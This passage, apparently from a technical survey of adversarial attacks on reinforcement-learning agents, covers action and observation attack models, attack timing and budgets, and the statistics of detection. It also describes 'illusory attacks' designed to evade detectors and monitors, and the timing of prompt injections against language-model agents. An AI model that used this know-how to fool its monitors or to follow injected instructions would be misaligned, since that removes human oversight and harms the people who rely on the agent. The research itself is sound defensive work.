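Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, model action attacks in two ways. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the attacker takes control at each step with probability α and chooses the action:

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α π̄(a | s)

Here π̄ is the attacker's policy. In the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), the attacker interferes at every step but only shifts the action. If the victim chooses b and the attacker b̄, the environment receives

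a = (1 − α) b + α b̄

Tessler and colleagues compare the PR-MDP to a sudden push on a robot and the NR-MDP to a constant force, such as the effect of extra weight. Both models are therefore useful even without an attacker. In their experiments on simulated robots, training against these disturbances improved performance even when the disturbances were absent.

In the PR-MDP with α = 0.1, the car at the junction drives on one time in ten even if its policy is always to brake. Its value falls from 8 to 6.12, the same as for a policy that brakes nine times in ten without an attacker. In the NR-MDP with the same α, if the car steers 10 degrees left and the attacker pushes for 30 degrees right, the wheels turn 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 degrees left.

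The PR-MDP and the NR-MDP call for different defences. Tessler and colleagues prove that the PR-MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. Either the victim or the attacker controls each step, so the victim gains nothing by being unpredictable. In the NR-MDP, the victim's and attacker's actions are combined. An attacker who can predict the victim's action can choose the most harmful perturbation to it, so the best policy may have to be random.

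Standen and colleagues restate the NR-MDP with a fixed limit, |a − a′| < Δ, on the difference between the chosen and the executed action, which makes it a slightly different threat model. If steering runs from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right and α = 0.1, Tessler's attacker can shift a centred wheel by up to 3 degrees and a wheel at full lock by up to 6. In the restated version, the limit is the same at every wheel position.

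### Models for several agents

Standen and colleagues compared eight models by which of five attacks each can represent. The MDP and the partially observable MDP can represent none, because they have only one decision-maker. The decentralised version for cooperative teams can't either, because all agents share one reward and so have no reason to attack. Stochastic games and POSGs give each agent its own reward, so they can represent forged messages and adversarial policies. The SA-MDP covers only observation attacks, the PR-MDP and NR-MDP cover only action attacks, and none of the eight models covers altered messages.

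To fill the gaps, they proposed two extensions of the POSG. The observation-adversarial POSG (OA-POSG) adds four functions or limits for each agent i:

- vᵢ, the perturbation, which produces the false observation;
- Δᵢ, the magnitude, which is the most that any one element of the observation may change;
- Σᵢ, the scope, which selects the elements that the attacker changes in a given state;
- Θᵢ, the tempo, which determines whether the attacker interferes in a given state.

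The action-robust POSG (AR-POSG) does the same for actions but omits the scope. In both models, the attacker interferes when Θᵢ(s) is at or below a threshold. The definitions use this threshold but do not list it among the model's parts.

Suppose three warehouse robots report their positions to one another by radio, and an attacker on the network wants robot 2 to hit robot 3 at a crossing. The tempo function switches the attack on when robot 2 is within five metres of the crossing. The scope is robot 3's reported position in robot 2's observation, and the perturbation moves that position back by the magnitude, one metre. The attack never switches on for robots 1 and 3. The OA-POSG can also represent altered messages because messages arrive as part of the observation.

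The comparison of the eight models covers what each represents directly, but a modeller can often represent more by reformulating the problem. Zhang and colleagues showed that an ordinary MDP can describe an observation attack if the victim's policy is fixed and the attacker is the decision-maker. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* models the defence problem as a partially observable game in which attacker and victim take turns. The main benefit of the new functions is that they require an author to specify who is under attack, where, when and by how much.

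The journal version of Standen and colleagues' survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), merges the two extensions into a single framework, the adversarial POSG (APOSG). *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) adapts this framework to an attacker who alters messages to one agent at a time. The variant adds a function that chooses the victim, another that chooses which messages to alter, and a number k of messages per step. Its tempo function gives the probability of an attack in each state, so it needs no separate threshold.

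### Budgets, training and joint attacks

The tempo in all these models depends only on the current state, so it cannot limit the total number of attacks in an episode. Suppose an attacker may interfere in at most three of 100 steps. The same state can occur at step 10, with three attacks left, and at step 90, with none, but the tempo must be the same both times. A probabilistic tempo doesn't enforce the limit either. An attacker who interferes with probability 0.03 at each step does so three times on average, but more than three times in about 35 per cent of episodes. The PR-MDP has the same problem.

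Adding the number of remaining attacks to the state makes the attacker's problem an MDP again. Each attack lowers this number by one, and at zero the attacker can only let the true observation through. With a limit of three attacks, 10,000 states become 40,000.

A related gap in B(s) is that it limits each false observation separately, so the sequence doesn't have to make sense as a whole. A University of Oxford project on "illusory attacks" notes that existing observation attacks have no limit on how detectable they are, so people or automated checks can detect them.

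These models also cover only attacks on agents that have finished training. *Model and Method* describes an attack on a cooperative team during training, in which the attacker corrupts how actions are sampled while the learner observes the results and adapts. To represent this attack, the models would have to include the policy in the state, because the policy changes during the attack. The paper suggests that attacks at deployment may exaggerate the danger, because the learner never had a chance to anticipate them.

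In their original survey, Standen and colleagues saw no need for a model that combines observation and action attacks, because observation attacks aim to change the victim's actions and action attacks do so directly. They acknowledged that a combined attack might work with smaller changes to observations and actions. Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) later built a combined attack in *SAJA*. At each step, it alters the observations of randomly chosen team members, lets them choose actions in response, and then alters those actions. The changes to observations and actions have separate limits, ε_s and ε_a.

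Guo and colleagues tested the attack on simulated teams of predators chasing prey. It did more damage than either of its parts alone in 10 of 12 settings. At most, it cut a team's average reward by 9.9 per cent, from 194.66 to 175.38. But random noise of the same size on observations and actions cut the reward to 177.22. Rewards varied so much between episodes that chance could easily account for the difference between the attack and the noise.

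The joint attack could also change both observations and actions up to their limits, while each separate attack could change only one of them. In another test with different limits, changing observations alone by up to 0.04 did about as much damage as changing observations and actions by up to 0.03 each. Guo and colleagues argue that the smaller changes are harder to detect.

SAJA may understate what a joint attack can do because it estimates damage using the value of acting in the false state, although the environment moves on from the true one. Zhang and colleagues had corrected this mismatch in an earlier attack. The mismatch may help explain why, in the setting with the largest effect, the observation part of SAJA did less damage than random noise on observations.

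A stronger reason to model both attacks together is that the victim can see the consequences of an action attack. If an attacker swaps the account number in a payment, the payment agent may read the bank's confirmation at the next step, notice the wrong account and try to recall the money. An attacker who can also edit the confirmation can keep the agent from noticing. The argument that action attacks make observation attacks unnecessary therefore holds for a single step, but not for an episode in which the victim can observe what happened and respond.

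## Timing, attack budgets and detection over an episode

An attacker who can alter what an agent observes or does still has to choose when to interfere. A car that steers slightly wrong for a moment on an empty straight road can correct itself, but the same error beside a cliff may be fatal. The difference between the best and worst action values measures how much a state exposes the victim:

gap(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

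This gap is the most return a victim can lose from one forced action in state s, assuming it would otherwise take its best action there and follows its policy undisturbed afterwards. The gap is 18.8 for the car that always brakes at the junction. It is close to zero in states where every action leads to much the same future.

Suppose an episode has ten steps, and a forced error makes the victim lose 1 point at eight of them and 40 points at each of the two critical steps. If an attacker picks two steps at random, the victim loses 2 × (8 × 1 + 2 × 40) / 10 = 17.6 points on average, compared with 80 if the attacker picks the two critical steps. A tester who counted wrong actions would record an error rate of 20 per cent in both cases. Of the 45 possible pairs of steps, 28 include neither critical step, so the victim loses only 2 points in 62 per cent of random attacks.

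The figure of 80 assumes that an error at one critical step doesn't change the loss from an error at the other. But if the first error crashes the car, the episode ends and the total loss is 40. Two errors can also cause a larger loss together than the sum of their separate losses. Suppose the agent that pays a company's suppliers checks the account number when it approves an invoice and again when it pays. An error in only one check loses almost nothing because the other check catches the false account, but errors in both send £40,000 to a thief.

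The costs do add up if each is measured in the state that the attacked agent has actually reached:

V(s₀) − V_att(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

Here V and Q are the values of the victim's policy without an attack, V_att is its value under attack, and the average is over attacked episodes. In the payment example, the first failed check adds almost nothing to the sum, but it puts the agent in a state where a second failure costs £40,000. An attacker who searched recordings of normal runs for large gaps would never see that state.

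### From every step to a single step

The first attacks on trained agents ignored timing. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered every image that reached agents playing four Atari games. Game images have no correct labels, so the team treated the agent's preferred action as the label and used gradients to push the agent away from it. Changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the agent's return by half or more. A change this small disappears when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format.

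Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out that in Pong, a table-tennis game, misleading the agent achieves nothing while the ball is far from its paddle. They made timing part of the attacker's problem:

minimise R(s₁ + b₁δ₁, …, s_L + b_Lδ_L) subject to bₜ ∈ {0, 1} and Σₜ bₜ ≤ Γ

R is the victim's expected return, bₜ is 1 at the steps the attacker alters, and Γ is the number of steps allowed. An episode of L steps offers 2ᴸ possible schedules, too many to search, so Lin and colleagues used a rule of thumb. Their strategically timed attack computes how strongly the victim prefers its favourite action to its least favourite,

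c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

and interferes whenever c(s) is at least a threshold β. It then alters the image so that the victim takes its least favourite action. In five Atari games, this did as much damage as attacking every step while altering about 25 per cent of steps on average. The threshold controls the number of attacks only indirectly, so the rule doesn't enforce the limit Γ.

The same paper introduced the "enchanting" attack, which steers the victim towards a state of the attacker's choice. The attacker first trains a model to predict future game images from a sequence of actions. The attack then repeats four steps:

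1. Sample 2,000 action sequences and predict where each one leads.
2. Keep the 400 that end closest to the target, sample new sequences that resemble them, and repeat until a good plan emerges.
3. Alter the current image so that the victim takes the first action of the plan.
4. Observe the real result and plan again from there.

For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in the other two, where enemies that move at random made the predictions less accurate. Lin and colleagues chose the targets by playing random actions and recording where they led, so every target was reachable and few were likely to be disastrous. The experiment therefore measured how well an attacker can steer an agent, but not how much harm the steering does.

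*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2020) replaced the preference rule with a forecast of the damage. In its critical-point attack, the attacker predicts where the victim will be M steps from now if left alone, and where it will be after each possible sequence of N forced actions. The attacker acts only if some sequence changes a measure of danger by more than a set amount. In the driving simulator TORCS, the measure was the car's distance from the centre of the road. The attacker tried 200 steering angles at each step and looked three steps ahead. A single forced steering action usually made the car crash or lose control.

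The strategically timed attack needed about 80 of the 400 steps to do the same damage. It tended to strike on straight stretches, where the driving agent strongly preferred one action because it was earning a high reward, but an error did little harm. The critical-point attack struck as the car approached a corner. This shows why c(s) can be a poor substitute for the gap in Q-values, because an agent may be almost certain to choose an action that is only slightly better than the alternatives.

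In Pong and Breakout, the critical-point attack needed two steps, while the strategically timed attack needed six and five respectively, or 9.0 and 4.5 per cent of steps. The improvement in these games is therefore smaller than it would appear from a comparison with the original 25 per cent.

To avoid having to design a measure of danger for each task, Sun and colleagues also trained an "antagonist", a second agent whose reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. It learns when to attack and which action to force, and stops when it has used up its attack budget. It needed three attack steps in the two Atari games and between one and five in four simulated-robot tasks. But both attacks need extensive preparation. The prediction models trained on about 20 million frames, and the robot antagonists on 8 million.

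### Recent work on timing

Newer attacks account more for how one step affects the next. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that both steers the victim into vulnerable states and exploits those the victim happens to reach. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that strikes a limited number of times per episode, choosing when by predicting the total loss in Q-value over several following steps. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the search for critical states to an attacker who can only interact with the victim, not alter its inputs.

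*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) returned to attacking at every step but made each change depend on the previous ones. Its attack performed about 3 per cent better than earlier attacks that also plan for future reward. This gain is small compared with the drop from 80 steps to one in TORCS, although the two results measure different things.

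A victim's memory can weaken or strengthen a brief attack. World-model agents, which plan with a learned model of their surroundings, combine each new observation with a running summary of earlier ones. According to *CIVA* (2026), one of an attacker's main difficulties is that these earlier observations dilute the attack. *CIVA*'s own attack alters every frame from a chosen starting time onwards. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, tests attacks on every nth frame to find the lowest frequency that destabilises the victim. If widely spaced changes still cause a large loss, the running summary may be amplifying them.

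An attacker who targets a language-model agent often chooses where to place text but not when the agent reads it. An entry in the agent's memory may lie dormant for many sessions. In *ToolHazard* (2026), a set of simulated environments for testing agents, injected instructions succeeded more often the earlier the agent met them. *VPI-Bench* (2025) found no general pattern for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. On email and messaging tasks, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late injections and one running on Sonnet 3.7 to early ones, though both were highly vulnerable in either case. The best moment to attack therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, so a test that always places the attack on the first page could miss the worst case.

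### Forms of budget over time

The attacks above are hard to compare partly because they work under different limits. Three forms are common, where δₜ is the change at step t and bₜ is 1 if the attacker interferes at that step:

| Budget | Condition | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Per step | ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε for every t | Small changes throughout the episode |
| Number of steps | Σₜ bₜ ≤ Γ | A few interventions, of any size unless there is a separate limit |
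| Total size | Σₜ ‖δₜ‖ ≤ B | Many small changes or a few large ones |

An attacker with a per-step budget can't save what it doesn't use. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023) gives the example of an attacker whose equipment harvests energy at a constant rate and has a small battery, so the budget refills at every step and any energy beyond the battery's capacity is lost. A total budget lets the attacker wait and choose when to spend it. The look-ahead action attack, described in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), distributes its effort over time and reduced returns more than a companion method from the same researchers. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument about attacks on training data, where strict limits on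 each item often waste the attacker's budget.

A total budget favours spreading the attack out more if it limits the sum of squared changes instead of the sum of their sizes. With a limit of B = 1 on the sum of sizes, Σₜ ‖δₜ‖, an attacker can change ten steps by 0.1 each or one step by 1. With the same limit on the sum of squares, Σₜ ‖δₜ‖², the attacker can change 100 steps by 0.1 each but still only one step by 1.

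Including the number of remaining attacks in the state also works for learned policies. *Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs* (2024) does this to keep such policies almost surely within their limit. An attacker can track a total-size budget the same way, but the remaining budget can take any value between 0 and B, so the attacker usually has to approximate.

The percentage of steps attacked needs careful interpretation because an attack can shorten the episode. One forced action is 0.25 per cent of a 400-step drive, but 1.5 per cent of the steps taken if the car crashes at step 67.

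### How evidence of an attack accumulates

Lin and colleagues and Sun and colleagues limit the number of attacked steps partly to avoid detection. Whether this works depends on how much each altered step gives away. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P_att ‖ P_clean) = Σₒ P_att(o) log [ P_att(o) / P_clean(o) ]

P_att(o) and P_clean(o) are the probabilities of observation o with and without the attack. The divergence is the average evidence that one attacked observation provides, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the steps are independent, their divergences add up, so an attack with a divergence of 0.05 nats per step has a total of 5 nats over 100 steps. For a detector with a fixed miss rate (the share of attacks it fails to catch), the false alarm rate then falls to roughly e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent.

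That estimate is accurate only for long sequences. Suppose each observation is a sensor reading with normally distributed noise, and the attack shifts the average reading by 0.32 standard deviations, which gives 0.05 nats. The best detector that catches 90 per cent of attacks has these false-alarm rates:

| Steps observed | Total divergence | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 nats | 83% |
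| 100 | 5 nats | 3% |
| 400 | 20 nats | About 1 in 4 million |

A change that is almost impossible to spot at one step is therefore easy to spot over a long episode. The 3 per cent at 100 steps is more than four times the rough estimate. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) warns that KL divergence may be a poor measure of stealth over short periods, as this gap illustrates.

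For an episode of any length, a detector's false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least ½e⁻ᴰ, where D is the total divergence. This follows from the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) applies to deceptive agents. If the attacker alters only five of the 100 steps, D is 0.25 nats and the sum is at least 39 per cent, so no detector can be reliable. But this protects the attacker only if each change is small, because a single observation that could never occur without an attack reveals it immediately.

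*Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies an actuator that secretly carries out different actions from those its controller orders. The controller sees every state but learns its average reward only at the end. Over an unlimited time, the actuator can escape detection only if its actions leave the probabilities of moving between states unchanged. Otherwise the controller's detection errors decline exponentially, at a rate that depends on how far those probabilities have shifted. An undetectable actuator can still reduce the reward. If two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities but one earns less, the actuator can always take the worse one, and the states will not reveal it.

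That analysis assumes that the controller knows how its environment normally behaves. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, consider a victim that has learned only Q-values, and an attacker who feeds it false observations from a model learned by eavesdropping. For each pair of state and action, the victim averages the difference between the value it expected and the value it found:

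Q̂(s, a) − r − γV̂(s′)

Here Q̂ and V̂ are its learned estimates. It raises an alarm if any well-tested average exceeds (1 + γ)ε̄, where ε̄ is an upper limit on the error in its Q-values. Rani and Franceschetti prove that this method is guaranteed to work in the long run only if the errors in the attacker's model shift the value of every state–action pair by more than 2(1 + γ)ε̄, so the victim has to know its environment better than the attacker does. With γ = 0.9 and ε̄ = 1, the shift must exceed 3.8. The paper extends the method to attackers who interfere only now and then.

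A detector that runs for months also has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyses a monitor that records whether each of H episodes was safe. The monitor raises an alarm only when the evidence for a change reaches log(H/α), where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm over the whole period. For 1,000 episodes and α = 0.05, the threshold is 9.9 nats. The limit on false alarms holds even if the episodes are not independent.

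### Illusory attacks

Observations from a real system follow patterns over time, which an attacker has to reproduce to avoid detection. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a study of attacks on building energy control, notes that simply plotting false readings could expose them if they break these patterns.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, made consistency over time part of the attacker's problem. An ε-illusory attack minimises the victim's return subject to

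D(ρ_clean ‖ ρ_att) ≤ ε

where ρ_clean and ρ_att are the probability distributions of everything the victim observes and does in an episode, without and with the attack. (The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one above, and governs how quickly misses decline at a fixed false-alarm rate.) If ε is 0, the attack is a perfect illusory attack, and no test of the victim's own observations and actions can detect it.

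The paper illustrates this with a one-step environment that starts in state 1 a third of the time and in state 2 otherwise. The victim has to choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the victim's average return from 1 to 0, but the victim then sees state 1 twice as often as it should. A perfect illusory attacker always shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and shows state 1 half the time when the true state is 2. The victim still sees state 1 a third of the time, so its observations give no evidence of the attack, but its average return falls only to 1/6.

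For longer episodes, Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect illusory attacks by showing the victim a mirror image of the true starting state and then simulating everything that followed. The victim saw a realistic system respond to its actions while the real one behaved differently. Victims can expose a replay attack, in which the attacker plays back old recordings, by adding small random variations to their actions and checking whether the observations respond. An illusory attacker's simulation also responds to these variations.

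The team tested the attacks on four simulated control tasks, using a detector set to raise false alarms in 3 per cent of unattacked episodes. The table compares ε-illusory attacks with an ordinary observation attack based on the SA-MDP, with the same limit on the change at each step:

| Task | Return without attack | Ordinary attack: return | Ordinary attack: detected | ε-illusory attack: return | ε-illusory attack: detected |
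|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9.3 | 100% | 11.0 | 3.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 95.6% | −261 | 1.6% |

The ε-illusory attacks did less damage than the ordinary ones, but episodes containing them were flagged as attacked no more often than unattacked episodes. Perfect illusory attacks could make changes of any size, yet in Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forwards, the victim still earned a return of 679 out of 958.

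These results are weaker evidence about ε-illusory attacks than the definition suggests. The true divergence is hard to compute, so training instead penalised observations that differed from the simulator's prediction based on the previous observation. The team also tuned the limit ε to the sensitivity of the detector used in the test, and a different detector might catch more attacks. Perfect illusory attacks don't have this weakness, but they need an accurate simulator, full control of the victim's observations and some randomness to conceal the false observations. If the environment is deterministic and the victim knows exactly where an episode starts, only the true observations are consistent with its actions. An independent sensor that the attacker can't tamper with would also expose the attack.

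Franzmeyer and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to watch short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and mark those in which the system differed from the one in an introductory video. The students marked 81 to 83 per cent of the videos with older attacks, but only 32.4 per cent of those with ε-illusory attacks and 34.2 per cent of those with no attack. The study is too small to show that people can't detect ε-illusory attacks. The CartPole videos were also only ten frames long, and the students wrongly marked a third of the unattacked videos.

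Detection also has to come early enough to prevent the damage. When Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted their scores for detection, they counted an attack as harmless if the detector flagged the episode at any point. That is reasonable if damage builds up slowly and the victim can switch to a safe fallback. In TORCS, however, a single forced steering action could cause a crash within about three steps, so a detector that needs 100 steps of evidence would flag the attack too late.

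## What the attacker knows and what the attacker wants

To make the car at the junction crash, an attacker needs to know that driving on is dangerous there and which false image will make the car drive on. The first depends on the traffic and the second on the car's policy. An attacker may know either without the other, so the usual single scale from white-box to black-box can't describe both kinds of knowledge separately.

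Behzadan and Munir separate information about the agent, such as its parameters and reward function, from information about the environment. They also ask how well the attacker can follow events during the attack. In Pong, an attacker who knows the game's dynamics and sees every action can predict what comes next and plan a sequence of false images. The same attacker may be unable to plan ahead with only a noisy or intermittent view of the actions.

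A full account of an attacker's knowledge has at least seven items:

| Item | What it tells the attacker |
|---|---|
| The victim's policy | How the victim reacts to each observation |
| The victim's value function | Which steps matter most to its return |
| The reward function | What the victim is trying to achieve |
| The environment's dynamics | Where each action leads |
| Other agents' policies | How teammates or rivals will respond |
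| The defence | Which changes it detects or filters out |
| The view during the attack | What is happening now, how accurately and how soon |

An attacker can know the environment without knowing the victim's policy. For example, anyone can download an Atari game and practice an attack on it. Conversely, an attacker who has stolen a delivery robot's policy but never seen its warehouse can make the robot turn left instead of right, but doesn't know which turn leads to a staircase. These kinds of knowledge are not fully independent, since an attacker who knows the policy, the dynamics and the rewards can work out the value function by simulation.

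Attacks labelled "black-box" can assume very different levels of access. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) lists what earlier attacks on teams assume. One of these attacks counts as black-box because it doesn't use the victims' policies, but it does use the victims' observations, actions and rewards, as well as the environment.

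### Surrogate models

An attacker who doesn't have the victim's policy can design false observations against a substitute model, or surrogate. This often works because different models trained on the same task tend to make the same mistakes. In an early experiment that Behzadan and Munir describe, more than 70 per cent of the altered images that fooled one game-playing agent also fooled another. The attacker in that experiment knew the victim's reward function and could train in the same environment.

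Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who can't use the environment and can only eavesdrop. A vehicle might send its camera images to a server and receive commands on a separate, encrypted channel. The attacker can read and alter the images, and the choice of surrogate depends on what else the attacker can read:

| Signals the attacker reads | What the surrogate learns to predict |
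|---|---|
| Images only | The next image |
| Images and rewards | The victim's return from the current state |
| Images and actions | The victim's next action |
| Images, actions and rewards | Any of these, plus the result of each possible action |

Even a model that only predicts the next image learns something about the policy, because the movement of a paddle on the screen reveals the action behind it. A model that imitates the victim's actions, however, doesn't show when an attack would do the most damage, and the attacker needs all three signals to work that out. The attacker uses one model to predict where each action would lead and another to estimate the value of the result, then attacks when the values differ widely between actions. Attacks using surrogates trained on such related tasks substantially reduced the performance of Atari agents.

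### Attacking a team without a surrogate

Imitating a policy takes at least pairs of observations and actions. Andam and colleagues asked whether an attacker with less information can still harm a cooperative team, and tested two threat models:

- Read and perturb. The attacker can record the agents' observations and alter them, like someone who intercepts network traffic.
- Perturb blind. The attacker can alter the observations but never sees them, like someone who sends false GPS signals.

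In both, the attacker knows how many agents there are, how many numbers each observation contains and what range they fall in. The attacker doesn't know the actions, rewards or policies, and has no access to the training environment. It can change each number in an observation by at most ε.

In both attacks, the attacker tries to make teammates disagree about their surroundings. In the combat game StarCraft, for example, agents often win by all firing at the weakest enemy. If each agent sees a different enemy as the weakest, they divide their fire.

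The attacker who can read observations uses the "Misalign" attack. It trains a neural network f to predict each agent's observation oᵢ from those of its teammates, o₋ᵢ, and measures the average error:

L(o) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖²

The error is low when the agents' observations are consistent with one another. The attack uses gradients to find the changes within the limit ε that maximize the error. These gradients come from the attacker's own network, so the attack needs nothing from the victims' policies.

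The blind attacker can't measure disagreement, so the "Hadamard" attack pushes the agents' observations in directions at right angles to one another. For four agents with four numbers each, the changes could be ε times these rows:

- (+1, +1, +1, +1)
- (+1, −1, +1, −1)
- (+1, +1, −1, −1)
- (+1, −1, −1, +1)

Any two rows are at right angles, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Every entry also uses the full budget. The method needs a length that is a power of two, so it changes only eight of the numbers in a 15-number observation.

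Both attacks were tested on 22 tasks with teams of three to 27 agents. Ten tasks involved collecting food on a grid, six involved warehouse robots and six were StarCraft battles. In six of the ten food-collection tasks, one or both of the new attacks did at least as much damage as an attack that used an imitation of the victims' policy. In five of the six StarCraft battles, Misalign beat the imitation attack at many budgets, and in two it came close to a white-box attack. The blind attack consistently beat random noise on the food and warehouse tasks, but in three StarCraft battles it was hardly better than noise.

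Misalign worked with observations from as few as 1,000 steps. It worked less well when agents could see only their immediate surroundings, because their observations then had less in common. It still worked well when the attacker could alter only half of the team's observations.

These attackers know little, so keeping policies and actions secret may offer little protection once an attacker can tamper with observations. But they have a lot of access. In the main experiments they alter every agent's observations, and Andam and colleagues deliberately do not address how an attacker would gain that ability. Gaining that access to 27 robots could be the hardest part of the attack.

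Attacks that exploit the same weakness can require different amounts of knowledge. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) studies agents that track their progress through a task with a list of stages and the events that move them from one stage to the next. In one example, an agent has to press a button to make a cookie appear in another room. An attacker who fools the agent with an invented event has to know which event matters at which stage, but one who deletes real events at random needs almost no such knowledge, and the agent may never learn that the cookie is there.

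### Knowledge that arrives late

*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 86 studies, notes that some threat models assume delayed knowledge, meaning that the system's state changes before the attacker has full access to it. If the delay is d steps, the attacker has to choose the change at step t using information about step t − d. At 50 km/h, a car travels about seven metres in half a second, so a false image designed for its old position may have no effect at the new one. By contrast, a delay of an hour may not matter for an attack on an invoice that waits a day for approval.

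Computation causes a similar delay. According to Demontis and colleagues, Tekgul and colleagues argue that a practical attack shouldn't depend on the current state, because the state may be different by the time the attacker finishes computing, and propose preparing one change in advance that works in many states.

### Goals over an episode

An attacker's goal is also harder to specify for an agent than for a classifier, because it may concern a single action, a whole episode or everything the agent does from now on. Five common goals can be written as objectives, where E is an average over attacked episodes:

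| Goal | Objective | Example for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the victim's return | Minimise E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] | Make it pay invoices late |
| Force an action a† at step t | Maximise P(aₜ = a†) | Make it approve one forged invoice |
| Reach a state in the set S† | Maximise P(sₜ ∈ S† for some t ≤ H) | Get a false account into the supplier database |
| Install a target policy π† | Minimise E[Σₜ d(π(sₜ), π†(sₜ))] | Make it always favour one supplier |
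| Maximise the attacker's own reward | Maximise E[Σₜ γᵗuₜ] | Get the attacker's own invoices paid early |

H is the attacker's deadline, d measures how much two policies' choices differ, and uₜ is the attacker's reward at step t. Lin and colleagues' "enchanting" attack tries to steer the agent into a chosen state. An attacker who poisons training can permanently give the agent a policy of the attacker's choosing.

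An attacker can also impose a new goal on a victim that has finished training. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, attached a small network to the input of Pong-playing agents and left the agents' parameters fixed. They trained the network to alter the images so that the agents would aim the ball at the middle fifth of the opponent's line. The eight attacked agents did this about as well as agents trained for the task from scratch. The attacker needs the victim's gradients and access to the game to train the network, but only needs to read and alter the images during the attack. If the victim's owner updates the policy, the attacker has to train the network again.

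The last objective in the table is the most general, because a suitable choice of uₜ can express the others. If uₜ = −rₜ, the attacker's gain is the victim's loss. If uₜ is 1 when the victim enters a chosen state and 0 otherwise, the attacker wants to bring the victim to that state. But when uₜ stands for something the attacker wants independently of the victim, such as money or time, the victim's return doesn't appear in the objective, so the attacker harms the victim only when doing so helps it get what it wants.

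*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) studies drivers with such a motive. Traffic signals count nearby cars by the messages those cars send, and each colluding car can pretend to be several cars. The colluding cars don't know the signals' policy, but they learn what to report by trial and error. Their reward is the negative of their average waiting time since their last reports. Earlier work on attacking traffic signals assumed full knowledge of the signals' policy and tried to maximise delay across the whole network.

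Suppose a colluding car claims to be five cars and gets a green light 20 seconds early, while three cars on the other road each wait 20 seconds longer, losing 60 seconds in total. If the other road is empty, the lie harms nobody. The colluders compete with one another for green lights, and Qu and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as more cars joined the group.

A guarantee against the attacker who minimises return also covers every other attacker with the same access, because none of them can push the return any lower. But it doesn't cover harms that the return doesn't measure.

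### Raising safety cost while reward stays normal

Designers often keep safety separate from reward. A team of robots might earn reward for finishing a task and incur a safety cost for dangerous movements, and learn to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost below a limit. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who alters the observations of some team members in order to

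maximise J_C(attacked) subject to ‖δₜⁱ‖ ≤ ε and J_R(attacked) ≥ J_R(normal) − η

J_C is the team's expected total safety cost, J_R is its expected return, δₜⁱ is the change to agent i's observation at step t, and η is the largest drop in return the attacker will accept. In the experiments η was zero, so an attack counted as stealthy only if the average return didn't fall.

If one robot moves dangerously, its teammates may get out of the way. The "MinMax" attack allows for this in two stages:

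1. Choose actions for the affected agents that score highest on the team's learned value estimates, even after the other agents respond in the way that lowers the score most, within a small range.
2. Search for small changes to the affected agents' observations that make them take those actions.

One version, MinMax-C, uses estimates of future safety cost. The attacker has white-box access to the policies and value estimates and sees the full state of the environment. Zhu and colleagues picked the affected agents at random rather than letting the attacker choose them.

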